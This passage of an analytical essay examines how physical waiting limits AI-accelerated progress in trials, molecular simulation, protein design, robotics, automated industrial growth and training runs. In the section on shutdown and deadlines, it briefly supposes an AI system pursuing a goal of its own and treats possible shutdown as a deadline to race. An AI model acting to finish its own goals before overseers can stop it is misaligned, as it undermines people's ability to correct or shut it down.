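Old medical records can't replace these trials because, as Tomašev and colleagues point out, they show correlations rather than causes. But frozen blood from an old trial may help, since researchers can run a new test on it and compare the results with deaths that have already happened. This could speed up the search for the markers of ageing that Amodei hopes for. It would work only if the old trial included a treatment that changed how long people lived, and few trials have.

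Regulators can also act before the proof is complete. Since 1992 the FDA has approved some drugs for serious diseases based on a surrogate measure that is only "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, and asked companies to confirm the benefit later. Patients get the drug years sooner, though some take one that turns out not to work.

### When a simulation is faster than the real process

Astronomers can calculate a century of a planet's motion in seconds. They know the equations, each step takes little computation, and they can check the result against old observations. Chip designers also simulate a chip's logic before making it, because a mistake would mean another three months of wafer processing.

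Proteins also follow known physical laws, but calculating their motion takes far more computation. In molecular dynamics, a computer works out the forces on every atom, moves each atom a tiny distance, and repeats. Some atoms complete a vibration in about ten femtoseconds (a femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second), so each step can cover only about two femtoseconds. The steps must run in order because each starts from the positions the last one produced. The table's figures are for a computer that completes 10,000 steps a second, a realistic speed for a small protein in water.

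| Simulated time | Steps needed | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 microsecond | 500 million | 14 hours |
| 1 millisecond | 500 billion | 19 months |
| 1 second | 500 trillion | 1,600 years |

Many proteins take milliseconds or longer to fold. Simulating one millisecond takes 50 billion times longer than the real event, so researchers use simulation to see how the atoms move rather than to save time. Dividing the atoms among more processors speeds up the simulation, but the processors have to exchange results after every step, which limits the gain. In 2010, D. E. Shaw Research simulated a millisecond using Anton, a computer it built for this purpose.

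Running many simulations side by side can help when most of the time goes to waiting for a chance event. Suppose a protein waits a millisecond on average before it starts to fold, is equally likely to start at any moment, and then folds within a microsecond. Among a thousand separate simulations, the first will start to fold after about one microsecond. The whole event then takes two microseconds of simulated time, which takes 28 hours to compute instead of 19 months. With a million simulations the wait nearly disappears, but the folding itself still takes 14 hours to compute. The method works less well for a protein that passes through several slow stages, because most short simulations would end before the protein left the first.

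A learned model can skip the steps. In 2025 researchers at Microsoft published BioEmu, which generates thousands of a protein's possible shapes in an hour on one graphics processor. It estimates how common each shape is, but doesn't show how the protein moves from one to another. As with the batteries, training the model required data that was slow to produce. This included laboratory measurements of protein stability and more than 200 milliseconds of molecular dynamics, which would take the computer in the table over 300 years to simulate.

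### Chaos and wrong equations

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches a thousand times its original size, the forecast stays useful for about 20 days. Measuring today's weather a thousand times more accurately would add only another 20 days. The limit for the real atmosphere is shorter because errors in small details grow faster than errors in large patterns. Meteorologists usually put it at about two weeks for day-to-day weather.

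Learned models have made weather forecasting cheaper and somewhat more accurate, but they haven't removed the limit set by chaos. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began daily runs of a model trained on about four decades of weather records, alongside its physics-based model. Chaos is less of an obstacle to predicting averages, so a climate model can estimate how hot summers will be in the 2050s even though nobody can forecast the weather on a particular day next summer.

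More computing doesn't help if a simulation's equations leave out something important, which is why Kelly insisted on checking simulations against real cells. Tomašev and colleagues describe simulations as often "crude approximations" of physical processes and recommend them as filters, not as replacements for experiments. They also warn that AI agents are good at finding designs that score well only because of a flaw in the simulation. The more designs a search covers, the more likely it is to find one of these.

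A simulation can still be useful as a filter. Suppose 100 of 10,000 designs would work, and a simulation passes 90 percent of those and 5 percent of the rest. The laboratory then has 585 designs to test instead of 10,000, and about 15 percent of them work instead of 1 percent. Each test takes as long as before, so the filter saves calendar time only if the laboratory could not have tested all 10,000 at once.

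### Proteins: prediction and design

Working out the structure of one protein in a laboratory used to take months or years. AlphaFold predicts one in minutes, and for many proteins the prediction is accurate enough that researchers no longer need the experiment. This was possible partly because AlphaFold was trained on about 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over half a century. A regular contest also tested prediction methods on unpublished structures, so researchers could see how far to trust the methods.

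Predicted protein structures now far outnumber measured ones. Biohub, a research institute funded by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, released 1.1 billion of them in May 2026, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg's Biohub unveils AI "world model" of proteins* (2026). Biohub says its system can compress years of protein research into hours or days. That may be true of finding a structure, but a structure alone doesn't show what the protein does. Arc Institute's *BioReason-Pro* reports that of the more than 250 million protein sequences in a standard database, fewer than 0.1 percent have a function established by experiment.

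A new protein design is harder to check on a computer, because nobody has measured a protein exactly like it. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI published *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, which included laboratory tests on five target proteins. GPT-6.2 worked out how a small protein might fit against each target and wrote code to explore possible shapes. Specialised models then supplied the amino acid sequences and helped choose which designs to make. The company Onava made and tested 322 of them, and 35, or 10.9 percent, bound to their targets, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported 19 percent, but for a different set of targets.

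The results varied widely between targets. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) lists 18 successes for the immune protein IL-17A but only one for TrkA, a receptor on nerve cells. GPT-6 did much better when it started from something that already worked. When it redesigned the binding loops of six small antibody fragments, 70 percent of the 182 new sequences bound.

On a computer-only test of designing a protein around a given feature, OpenAI's strongest internal model succeeded with 43.7 percent of its designs, compared with 27.8 percent for RFdiffusion. It is hard to predict laboratory results from such scores. In an earlier post, *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences*, OpenAI wrote that computer-only evaluations of protein models are often of limited value.

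A success rate of 11 percent can be enough to finish this stage in one round. By the formula for parallel attempts, 26 designs would give a 95 percent chance of at least one that binds. At a success rate of 50 percent, five designs would be enough. The laboratory would make fewer proteins, but the round would still take the three to six weeks that Cutts and colleagues give for a new protein. A target like TrkA, where perhaps one design in 60 works, would need about 180 designs, which still fits in one round. Earlier physics-based methods often required researchers to test tens of thousands of designs per target, so the improvement has saved a lot of laboratory work.

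A prediction would save a round of testing only if it were so reliable that nobody needed to check it. Binding is also only the first requirement for a medicine. As oaoage notes, tests of specificity, stability, biological activity and safety come later. Some of these can run side by side in a few weeks, but safety tests in animals and people take longer, and a better model of binding doesn't shorten them.

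### Robots that practise in simulation

*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* cites robotics as a case where thinking can replace testing, since AI systems have learned to control robots "sometimes using pure simulation". In 2021, researchers at ETH Zurich and Nvidia simulated thousands of copies of a four-legged robot at once on a single graphics processor. Even at normal speed, 4,000 copies together gain more than five months of experience in an hour. The simulated robot learned to walk on flat ground in under four minutes, and the same method produced a controller that worked on a real robot.

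Walking suits simulation because the equations for rigid moving parts are well known and quick to compute, and the result can be checked in a few minutes by switching on the robot. Skills learned in simulation transfer less reliably to the real world when a task depends on friction, soft materials or many points of contact. To allow for differences between simulation and reality, engineers often vary the simulated weights, friction and motor delays, so that the robot learns to handle a range of conditions that they hope includes the real one. OpenAI used this method in 2019 to train a robot hand to turn a Rubik's cube. After the equivalent of about 13,000 years of simulated practice, the hand completed the hardest scrambles only about 20 percent of the time.

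A small amount of real experience can correct a simulation. In 2025, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Nvidia trained a humanoid robot to copy athletic movements in simulation, then recorded its errors when it performed them in the real world. They trained a second model on these errors and used it to correct the simulation and train the robot further. This takes hours of real movement instead of years. The method works for errors that show up quickly, but learning how a worn gearbox behaves requires waiting for one to wear out or aging one artificially.

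### Faster instruments

The Human Genome Project, which began in 1990, finished early partly because its researchers sped up the measurements. According to *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, it also came in $300 million under its $3 billion budget. The fastest progress came between early 1999 and June 2000, when the share of the genome in draft form rose from about a tenth to about nine-tenths. That was before the final two years, where the paper places most of the mapping. Much of the time after June 2000 went into filling gaps and correcting errors.

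New machines made this possible by reading DNA in thin glass tubes, which needed much less human work than the slabs of gel laboratories had used before. To see why the machines mattered so much, suppose each of the genome's 3 billion letters needs eight readings and one machine reads 500,000 letters a day. The job takes 48,000 machine-days, or 240 days with 200 machines. With 200 machines a tenth as fast, it would take about six and a half years.

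About 8 percent of the human genome remained unread until 2022 because reading it required a different kind of instrument. The machines of 2003 read fewer than 1,000 letters at a time, too few to show where a piece of DNA belonged in a long, repetitive stretch, so using more of them would not have helped. Researchers completed the genome with machines that read much longer pieces.

Reading one person's genome has also become much quicker. In 2025 a team from Roche, the Broad Institute and Boston Children's Hospital went from a DNA sample to a list of genetic variants in under four hours. Tomašev and colleagues note that the cost of sequencing has fallen by several orders of magnitude. But the inflation-adjusted cost per approved drug has roughly doubled every nine years, despite better screening and computer-aided design. Clinical trials are a major reason, and faster sequencing does little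 to shorten them.

A faster test may depend on instruments that take decades to become available. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* points out that a civilization with satellites could have tested general relativity in less than a day by comparing clocks. A clock on a GPS satellite gains about 38 microseconds a day relative to clocks on the ground, a difference that atomic clocks can easily measure. But atomic clocks and satellites didn't exist until the 1950s, so waiting for the 1919 eclipse was much faster.

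Whether a new instrument saves time depends on how many rounds remain. If it takes time B to build and cuts each of R rounds from L to l, stopping work to build it pays off only if:

R × (L − l) > B

Suppose a faster instrument takes two years to build and cuts each round of experiments from six months to one. A team that stops experimenting to build it will finish sooner only if at least five rounds remain. With ten rounds left, it would finish in 34 months instead of 60. If other people build the instrument while the team continues with the old method, the team completes four rounds in the first two years and the other six in the next six months, finishing in 30 months.

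## Growth when every new machine takes time to build

If robots could do all the work of mining, manufacturing and construction, an economy could grow without waiting for a larger human workforce. It could use most of its output to build more robots, power plants and factories, which would then build still more. But a factory produces nothing until it is finished, and the economy would face that delay again with every generation of machines.

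### A one-sector model with a delay

Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, uses a simple model of this delay in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series on how fast a fully automated economy could grow. Let K be the stock of capital, which here means machines and factories, and let a be the amount of new capital that each unit of capital produces in a year. The economy reinvests everything it makes. If new capital starts working only after a lag of τ years, the capital that starts working today comes from what the economy produced τ years ago:

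dK/dt = a × K(t − τ)

Suppose K grows exponentially at a rate g. The stock τ years ago was then e^(−gτ) times today's stock, so:

g = a × e^(−gτ)

The growth rate appears on both sides of the equation because the same lag holds back growth more when the economy is growing faster. The faster the economy grows, the smaller it was, relative to its size today, when it started building the machines that are now being finished.

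If the lag is much shorter than the doubling time, g is close to a, its value with no lag. If the lag is long, g is roughly ln(aτ)/τ. It then rises only with the logarithm of productivity, so even large productivity improvements speed up growth only a little. The table gives exact solutions for a six-month lag. The doubling time is 0.693/g.

| New capital per unit of capital per year (a) | Growth rate per year (g) | Doubling time | Doubling time with no lag |
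|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 12 months | 8 months |
| 10 | 2.65 | 95 days | 25 days |
| 100 | 5.72 | 44 days | 2.5 days |

A hundredfold gain in productivity makes growth only about eight times as fast. In the last row, the economy doubles every 44 days even though each machine takes six months to start working, because each unit of capital makes 100 more in a year. Six months ago the economy was about one-seventeenth of its current size, but it was already producing enough new capital to keep up that pace.

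Doubling productivity speeds up growth more than halving the lag at the top of the table, but less at the bottom. At a = 1, doubling productivity raises the growth rate by 61 percent and halving the lag raises it by 16 percent. At a = 100, doubling productivity raises it by 18 percent and halving the lag by 65 percent. With a six-month lag, the two raise growth equally when the economy doubles about every four months.

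Consuming half the output has the same effect as halving a. It cuts the growth rate by 42 percent at a = 1, but by only about 18 percent at a = 100. Extra investment therefore speeds up growth only a little in a very productive economy with long lags.

Unlike the speedup in Amdahl's law, growth in the delay equation has no ceiling as productivity rises. But raising productivity from a = 100 to a = 1,000 adds only about 3.6 to the growth rate instead of multiplying it by ten.

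### Estimating growth from US industry

To estimate a for a real economy, Binder used the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each industry buys from the others. He combined them with data on how much equipment each industry has and how quickly it wears out. In a growing economy, the output of all sectors has to cover three uses:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the output of each sector. Ax is what the sectors use up in production, such as the steel in a car. Dx replaces worn-out capital, and gBx is the new capital needed to grow at rate g. Suppose an economy has one sector, and each dollar of yearly output uses up 40 cents of materials, wears out 10 cents of equipment and requires 80 cents of capital. If the remaining 50 cents all goes into new capital, the economy grows at 0.50/0.80, or about 63% a year. With 398 sectors, the calculation also finds the mix of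 industries that grows fastest, which has far more machinery and metal production than today's economy.

Binder assumed that robots and AI do all the work with today's production methods, that a robot's body costs $30,000, and that plants run day and night except for normal maintenance. If the economy reinvests everything and there are no lags, it grows at a rate of 0.79 a year and doubles in about ten and a half months. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, doubling takes 18 months. Adding lags gives the following doubling times.

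| Lag for buildings and other structures | With a five-week lag for equipment | With a six-month lag for equipment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 months | 13 months |
| Six months | 13 months | 14 months |
| One year | 14 months | 15 months |
| Two years | 17 months | 18 months |

With a = 0.79 and a six-month lag on everything, the one-sector equation gives a growth rate of 0.59, close to the full model's 0.58. Lags slow growth only slightly here because they are short compared with the doubling time.

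The lags in the table are also shorter than the construction times they represent. If a factory takes six months to build, the first materials wait six months and the last hardly wait at all, so Binder counts an average lag of three months. This works well when the economy doubles in about a year. At very high growth rates the average is too short, because the materials used first then account for most of the growth lost to waiting. At a growth rate of 5.7 a year, a six-month build would be equivalent to a lag of nearly four months.

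Binder's overall estimate, which also allows for costlier mining and energy, is a doubling time of 14 months with normal maintenance stops, or nine months if every plant could run without stopping. Growth would be slower in an economy that consumed part of its output. Binder's summary of the series, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), gives a doubling time of 20 months for an economy that reinvests half.

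Today's methods suit expensive workers and low interest rates, so Binder also calculated growth with methods better suited to cheap robot labour. An automated mine needs no offices, payroll staff or drivers' cabs. Equipment could also be cheaper and less durable. If the economy doubles every year, it grows about a billionfold over a machine's 30-year life, so what the machine produces in its last decades hardly matters. Some older methods would help too, because a 1947 steel mill used more labour but less machinery per tonne of steel.

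With these changes, Binder's central estimate is a doubling time of four to eight months. The most certain improvement is removing what only human workers need. Combined with shorter construction times, it gives a doubling time of about nine months. The faster figures depend on rougher assumptions. For example, the AI model Claude estimated how much engineers could reduce the cost of each kind of equipment, without supporting measurements.

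### Which delays count

Binder bases the lags on how long it takes to make and install things, and leaves out the time orders spend in a queue. The lag for a large transformer includes only the three months of fabrication. This makes sense for an economy that has already expanded every industry in the right proportions, because manufacturers would have enough capacity to start each order promptly. It would be wrong for the first few years, when turbine makers would still have their present factories and backlogs.

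For the fastest case, Binder removes all permit time and shortens physical work to the best demonstrated times, with robot crews working around the clock. He keeps some time for concrete to harden, furnace linings to cure, catalysts to reach working condition, and crops and cells to grow. Precast concrete still takes two weeks to cure, and cell cultures for making drugs still take 30 to 60 days. Most manufacturing cycles shrink to a third of their present length, but farming and forestry cycles shrink only to 80 percent.

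Some of these minimum times could fall further. Builders already have faster ways to cure concrete, and better engineers might shorten the time Binder allows for chip factories to raise their yields. But eliminating permits and building everywhere at record speed would be a very large change from today.

A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that advanced chips might hold back the whole economy because their production is complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital the economy needs, and that the economy could make up for a long lead time by building more chip factories in advance.

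The delay equation shows when this reply works. At a growth rate of g, a lag of τ years multiplies the effective cost of capital by e^(gτ). If a new chip supply takes three years to create, the multiplier is about six at a growth rate of 0.6 a year, which an economy could afford for a small industry. At 1.5 a year, which means doubling every five and a half months, the multiplier is 90. Chips could become a serious limit at that rate unless the economy found a quicker way to make them or needed far fewer.

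### The first doubling

Today's economy makes many consumer goods but few machine tools, so it could not immediately grow at the maximum rate. Binder modelled the transition to that rate with 71 sectors, each limited by its existing capacity, and kept consumption at or above today's level. He measured the size of the economy by its energy output, since everything needs energy. The table assumes the economy saves up to half its output.

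| Average construction lag | First doubling of energy output | Further time to the second doubling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 years | 1.9 years |
| Six months | 4.3 years | 2.3 years |
| One year | 5.8 years | 2.6 years |

A six-month lag delays the first doubling by 1.7 years, probably because several waits follow one another. The economy has to make more machine tools before it can equip the factories that make power equipment, and then it has to build the power plants. By the second doubling, all these industries are growing together, so the same lag adds only about five months.

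Energy is slow to double because the industry is already large and each new power plant needs a lot of capital. Machinery and metals are smaller industries, and without lags they could double in months. The number of robots would rise from almost none to tens of millions within a few years. Binder compares the early years of this growth with a projection by Denain and Rivière, who estimated lower annual production based on the supply of parts.

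The size of the initial investment matters less than one might expect. In a simpler model, investors put a fixed share of the existing economy's output into a separate automated sector that reinvests everything it makes. If the share is 13 percent, about what the United States now invests in physical capital, total output doubles in about five years. If it is 0.1 percent, doubling takes about twelve. Investing less than a hundredth as much therefore delays this by about seven years, because the smaller sector needs to double only a few more times to reach the same size.

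### How quickly robots could double

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, made a rougher estimate in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They assumed present-day physical technology and plenty of AI to plan the work and control the machines. They used two methods and estimated that the number of robots would initially double in about a year.

The first method compares what factories produce with what they cost. In 2022, US manufacturers produced $2.60 of value for every $5.40 of physical capital. If all that value were new capital, the existing stock would double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar thought better management by AI could cut this time by a factor of two to four, and that working day and night would roughly offset the cost of replacing human labour. They therefore estimated a doubling time of a year or less.

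Dividing capital by output ignores what the added capital itself produces. If reinvestment is immediate, the same figures give a doubling time of 17 months. A six-month lag lengthens it to 21 months, close to the original two years.

The second method starts with a robot that does the work of six manual workers because it works longer hours and is twice as productive. Each worker earns $40,000 a year, so the robot's work is worth $240,000 a year. If the robot costs $100,000 to make, it pays for itself in five months. But that price includes only a small part of the factory's cost, because today's factories spread their cost over many years of production. Robots doubling every few months would need new factories almost at once, and building those in weeks would be extremely expensive. For these reasons, Davidson and Hadshar raised the estimate from five months to between one and two years.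 They then lowered it to about one year because AI would make planning and design cheaper.

They put less weight on this second method. Near the end of their appendix, they describe the likely initial doubling time as "a few years", which is noticeably longer than their headline figure. The most recent doubling in the world's stock of robots took six years, while fast-growing products such as solar panels and smartphones have doubled about every two years.

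Davidson and Hadshar expect later doublings to be faster because manufacturers learn as they produce more. From the history of other industries, they estimate that the number of robots would double one to five times before robots became half as expensive to make. They then assume that halving the cost doubles the growth rate. If this continued until the Earth had no energy for more robots, they calculate that the doubling time would fall to a few days with slow learning and a few hours with moderate learning. With the fastest learning they considered, it would fall to less than a second, which shows that the trend can't continue until energy runs out.

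In the delay equation, halving the cost of a machine doubles a, but it doubles the growth rate only if the lag is very short. Suppose the number of robots would double every year without any lag, and robots then become a hundred times cheaper. Their number would double in less than four days if new factories and robots could start work immediately, but in 30 days with a three-month lag. Doubling in days would require both cheaper machines and construction lags of about a week or less.

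### Fruit flies and rats

Davidson and Hadshar used living things to estimate how short doubling times could eventually become. Some bacteria double in well under an hour, but a bacterium may be too simple to build an industrial economy. Fruit flies have brains and can double in days under ideal conditions. Rats are stronger and more capable, and can double in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar therefore proposed a doubling time of days or weeks as an upper bound on the speed of robot growth.

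The fruit fly is an example of fast growth with a long lag. It takes seven days to grow from egg to adult, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day. If half the eggs become females and none of the flies die, the delay equation gives a doubling time of about 27 hours. Laying twice as many eggs would shorten this to 23 or 24 hours, and growing up in half the time would shorten it to about 15.

In the discussion of *The Industrial Explosion*, a commenter asked why biology should set an upper bound on growth. The cheetah is not the fastest possible runner, so evolution may not have found the fastest way to reproduce either. One of the report's authors agreed that "upper bound" was the wrong term. Engineers might do better than evolution, but the true limit could also be slower than a fly's rate of reproduction, because flies may be unable to make the machines an economy needs, such as turbines,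 chips and cranes.

Another commenter suggested growing small, fly-like creatures and then merging them into large robots made of living tissue, much as a caterpillar's body reorganises into a butterfly. If 1,000 creatures of one milligram each doubled in number every two days, they would provide enough tissue for ten billion 100-kilogram robots after about 100 days. Someone replied that metamorphosis changes one animal and is not known to join millions together. Larger and more complex organisms also tend to take longer to reproduce.

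Food supplies would also limit how long such robots could keep doubling quickly. Ten billion of them would weigh a trillion kilograms, about a third as much as the world's yearly grain harvest. Half of that growth would happen in the last two days, so farms would have to grow most of the food beforehand.

### Why smaller machines are faster to build

The best reason to expect much shorter lags is that small machines take less time to make. If a cutting tool or robot arm moves at the same speed but everything is a fifth as long, each movement covers a fifth of the distance and takes a fifth of the time. Small objects also have more surface area for their mass, so they can take in materials faster relative to their weight.

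Carl Feynman used this argument in *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* (2024) to design the "Autofac", a metal box about a metre across with small machine tools and a robot inside. He estimated that a machinist would need about a year to copy a full-size machine shop. Making everything a fifth as large divides the time by five, and working without rest divides it by four. Feynman doubled the result because the robot would be clumsier than a person, for a total of about five weeks per copy.

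A full-size automated shop would take 25 weeks to copy itself. After two years there could be about a million Autofacs, weighing 50 million kilograms in total, but only 16 full-size shops, weighing 100,000 kilograms. To make large goods, Feynman would let the small machines multiply first, then have them build larger versions near the end. The slower, larger machines would then add waiting time only after most of the growth.

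In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) compared 126 species and nine existing or proposed artificial systems, from microscopic organisms to factories. They found that the time to make a copy rises with roughly the fourth root of mass, so something 10,000 times lighter copies itself about ten times as fast. A machine shop at one-fifth scale is 125 times lighter, so by this trend it would be 3.3 times as fast rather than five times, and Feynman's five weeks would become nearly eight. However, the trend comes mostly from living things, and Freitas and Merkle note that motors and engines follow different scaling laws.

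A machine's mass is only one influence on how long it takes to copy itself. A simple robot made of LEGO copied itself much faster than its weight would suggest, and Freitas and Merkle point to the number of parts and how much a machine has to make from raw materials. When a small machine assembles finished parts, much of the waiting happens earlier, while those parts are being made.

Each copy of the Autofac would need a one-kilogram "starter pack" of electronics and other parts that the machine can't make. Most of the machine's weight is steel, but one commenter argued that the effort needed to make each part is a better measure than weight. If the number of Autofacs doubled every five weeks, the outside factories making the packs would have to double their output just as fast or build up a huge stock beforehand.

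### Steel, mines and power plants

Some industrial equipment works badly at a small scale. Feynman notes that ovens and electric motors don't shrink in proportion with other tools. A steel mill has a minimum size because a small mass of molten metal loses heat too quickly. Feynman guesses that the smallest practical mill could supply about 15,000 Autofacs. A billion Autofacs would then need about 67,000 mills, half of which would have to open in the last five weeks of growth.

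Mining adds another lag. Poorer ore alone slows growth only slightly, because most mining uses a small part of the economy's capital. In Binder's model, growth falls only from 0.79 to 0.77 a year if copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines need ten times as much capital. A rough calculation from the same figures suggests that a five-year delay in opening those mines would lower growth to about 0.72, and the same delay for oil and gas fields would lower it to about 0.44. With the oil and gas delay, the economy would take 19 months to double instead of ten and a half.

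Cheap oil would also run out after the economy had grown about fourfold. Before counting construction delays, an economy running on solar panels and four-hour batteries would double in about 18 months at the costs Binder projects for 2030, and one running on nuclear power would double in about 17. Using solar power through the night would require more storage, which would slow growth further.

Later in the series, Binder considers how much faster energy production could grow with better technology. A power system can't double faster than it can produce the energy needed to build another one. Today's solar farms are made to last for decades, so they contain a lot of protective material. Binder sketches a thin solar film that robots would roll out on the ground and replace after a year. With batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line, the system could generate as much energy in about ten days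 as was used to make it.

The doubling time is 13 days when we include the energy needed to build the factories and machines that make the system, and 16 days when we also include construction and processing lags. For example, refining copper takes about a week, and panels installed at sunset produce no power until morning. Transport delays of up to 12 days between steps could lengthen the doubling time to about a month. The design depends on solar cells that no one yet makes at large scale, and on a battery catalyst that researchers have tested for hundreds of hours rather than a year.

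The rest of the economy might not keep up. Binder thinks vehicles, robots and chips could be harder to speed up because they have longer supply chains. If a chip factory took a year to build, an economy doubling every 16 days would grow several millionfold before the factory was finished. It could sustain that pace only if it built chip factories much faster or needed hardly any new chips.

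## What more compute and money buy before a deadline

Someone with a deadline cares less about a project's average speed than about its chance of finishing in time. Extra resources can greatly raise that chance, but only if the necessary rounds of work fit before the deadline.

### Three rounds in a year

Suppose a team has a year to reach a goal and each round of experiments takes four months. Each variant it tries has a 10 percent chance of working, independently of the others, and one success is enough. With one variant per round, the team tries three in the year, and the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9^3, or 27 percent. Five variants per round raise the chance to 79 percent, and twenty raise it to over 99 percent.

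Many goals need several successes in order, because each stage builds on the one before. If a round fails, the team has to repeat that stage. If there is time for three rounds before the deadline, a two-stage goal needs at least two of them to succeed, and a three-stage goal needs all three.

| Variants per round | One stage | Two stages | Three stages | Four stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 3% | 0.1% | 0 |
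| 5 | 79% | 37% | 7% | 0 |
| 20 | 99.8% | 96% | 68% | 0 |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 0 |

Going from five variants to twenty raises the chance of finishing within the year by about 20 percentage points for a one-stage goal and 61 points for a three-stage goal. Extra money helps most when the stages only just fit before the deadline, because there is no time to repeat a failed round. Four stages take at least 16 months, so they can't be finished within the year at any budget.

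A team often doesn't know how many stages lie ahead. If the deadline leaves time for only three stages, and the team thinks three and four are equally likely to be needed, even an unlimited budget gives it only a 50 percent chance of finishing on time.

Shared mistakes limit the chance of success, as they did in Scherer's parallel projects. If all twenty variants per round rely on the same assumption, which is 70 percent likely to be right, the chance of reaching a one-stage goal is already very close to its limit of 70 percent. Basing ten of the twenty on a different assumption that is independent of the first and equally likely to be right raises the chance to 89 percent with no extra spending.

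### Spending early to save time later

A team that needs four stages could spend its money on shorter rounds. If each round took three months, four would fit in the year, and twenty variants per round would give a 60 percent chance of success.

The money has to arrive early enough, though. For example, an instrument might take four months to build and cut each later round to two and a half months. If the team starts building it on the first day, alongside the first round, it can finish four rounds in eleven and a half months. If it starts four months later, the instrument is ready after the second round, and only one more round fits before the deadline. The team therefore has a 60 percent chance of success if it buys the instrument at the start of the year, and no chance if it waits four months.

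### Patience, shutdown and rivals

Without a deadline, a team that tests one variant per round has a 79 percent chance of success after 15 rounds, or five years. Testing five variants per round for a year gives the same chance but costs more on average, as in Scherer's model. The slower team could also reach the four-stage goal, but it would need an average of 40 rounds, or more than 13 years. Fixed time therefore causes diminishing returns only when there is a deadline.

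The possibility of being shut down works like a soft deadline. Suppose an organisation, or an AI system pursuing a goal of its own, has a 2 percent chance each month of losing the ability to continue. Its chance s of surviving a four-month round is about 92 percent. If each round succeeds with probability p, the chance of reaching a one-stage goal before a shutdown is:

P = ps / (1 − (1 − p)s)

This gives a P of 54 percent with one variant per round, 83 percent with five and 91 percent with twenty. No budget can raise P above 92 percent, because the first result takes four months to arrive. The formula also applies when the value of success shrinks by 2 percent a month. P is then the average share of the original value that remains when the project succeeds.

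Rivals also create deadlines, but they face the same minimum times. If two companies both need four rounds of four months each and one starts six months earlier, it can finish 16 months after it starts, and the other can finish six months after that.

Waiting for physical processes reduces the advantage of thinking faster. In the five-year project used to illustrate Amdahl's law, a company that thinks a hundred times as fast as people finishes only about four months before one that thinks ten times as fast.

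Slow construction can also make a head start less valuable. If two countries with equal factories begin building robots nine months apart, and the number of robots doubles every month, the leader will have 512 times as many as its rival when the rival begins. If the number doubles once a year, which is closer to the estimates for early growth, the leader will have only 1.7 times as many.

Followers can save time by learning which approaches worked for the leader. They should then need fewer experiments and could use more of their computing to train the final product. Epoch AI looked for this pattern in the accounts of two Chinese AI companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. MiniMax's spending fit the pattern, but Z.ai's didn't. The evidence is inconclusive because the comparison had only three data points.

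### The waits that remain in AI research

The argument about physical waiting is hardest to make for AI research, because most AI experiments are computations. A researcher can test an idea on a small model in minutes or hours, and faster chips shorten that time, though some longer waits remain.

Large training runs take months. Some evaluations are also slow, because the direct way to learn whether an AI agent can manage a month-long project is to let it try. Faster chips shorten such a test if the agent spends most of the month computing, but not if it spends the time waiting for customers or deliveries. Developers can test the agent on shorter tasks instead, provided that success on them predicts success on long ones.

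New chips take longest, because wafers take months to process and new factories take years to build.

People also cause delays. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes AI agents doing a growing share of the company's research. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks, and computing power is another limit.

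When one project has to wait, its computing power can go to another. In August 2026, OpenAI put extra security restrictions on a model called Astra. The following week, the chip allocation for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent. Other models took up about 85 percent of the freed capacity, but this did not recover the time lost on Astra.

### How long to train a model

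Developers have some control over how long a training run lasts. According to Epoch AI, the time spent training leading language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. Longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018.

A longer run isn't always better, as Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run* explains. A developer with a fixed release date can start early and train for longer, or wait and start with better hardware. If algorithms and hardware together improve at a rate g and the developer can't upgrade them during the run, the useful training from a run of length T is proportional to:

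T × e^(−gT)

This is largest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and that hardware provides 1.35 times as much computing for the same money each year. Together they improve about fourfold a year, so g is 1.4 and the best length for a training run is 8.6 months. On current trends, training runs would reach that length around 2027. Developers can sometimes add new chips during a run, which weakens the assumption of fixed hardware.

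This is an upper limit on how long a run is worth continuing, and it shrinks when progress speeds up. If algorithms became twice as efficient every month, the best run length would be about six weeks. A three-month run today is therefore poor evidence that training has to take three months. The minimum training time depends on how quickly extra chips can do the work.

### Adding chips to one training run

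In each step of training, the model processes a batch of examples, and the computer uses the errors to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Each step starts from the weights adjusted in the previous one, so the steps must run one after another. Within a step, the data must also pass through the model's layers in order. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, identify these two sequences as the main obstacles to spreading a training run over more and more chips.

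More chips can process a larger batch in the same time. A larger batch gives a better estimate of how to adjust the weights, so the model needs fewer steps. But *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) explains that beyond a critical batch size, the number of steps falls much more slowly than the batch grows. A common approximation is:

steps = S_min × (1 + B_c/B)

Here B is the batch size, B_c is the critical batch size, and S_min is the number of steps the model would need even with an unlimited batch. For example, suppose a run at the critical batch size takes 90 days. If the developer adds chips in proportion to the batch and each step takes as long as before, the result is:

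| Chips and batch size, relative to the original | Training time | Total chip time, relative to the original |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 days | 1 |
| 2 | 68 days | 1.5 |
| 4 | 56 days | 2.5 |
| 8 | 51 days | 4.5 |
| No limit | 45 days | No limit |

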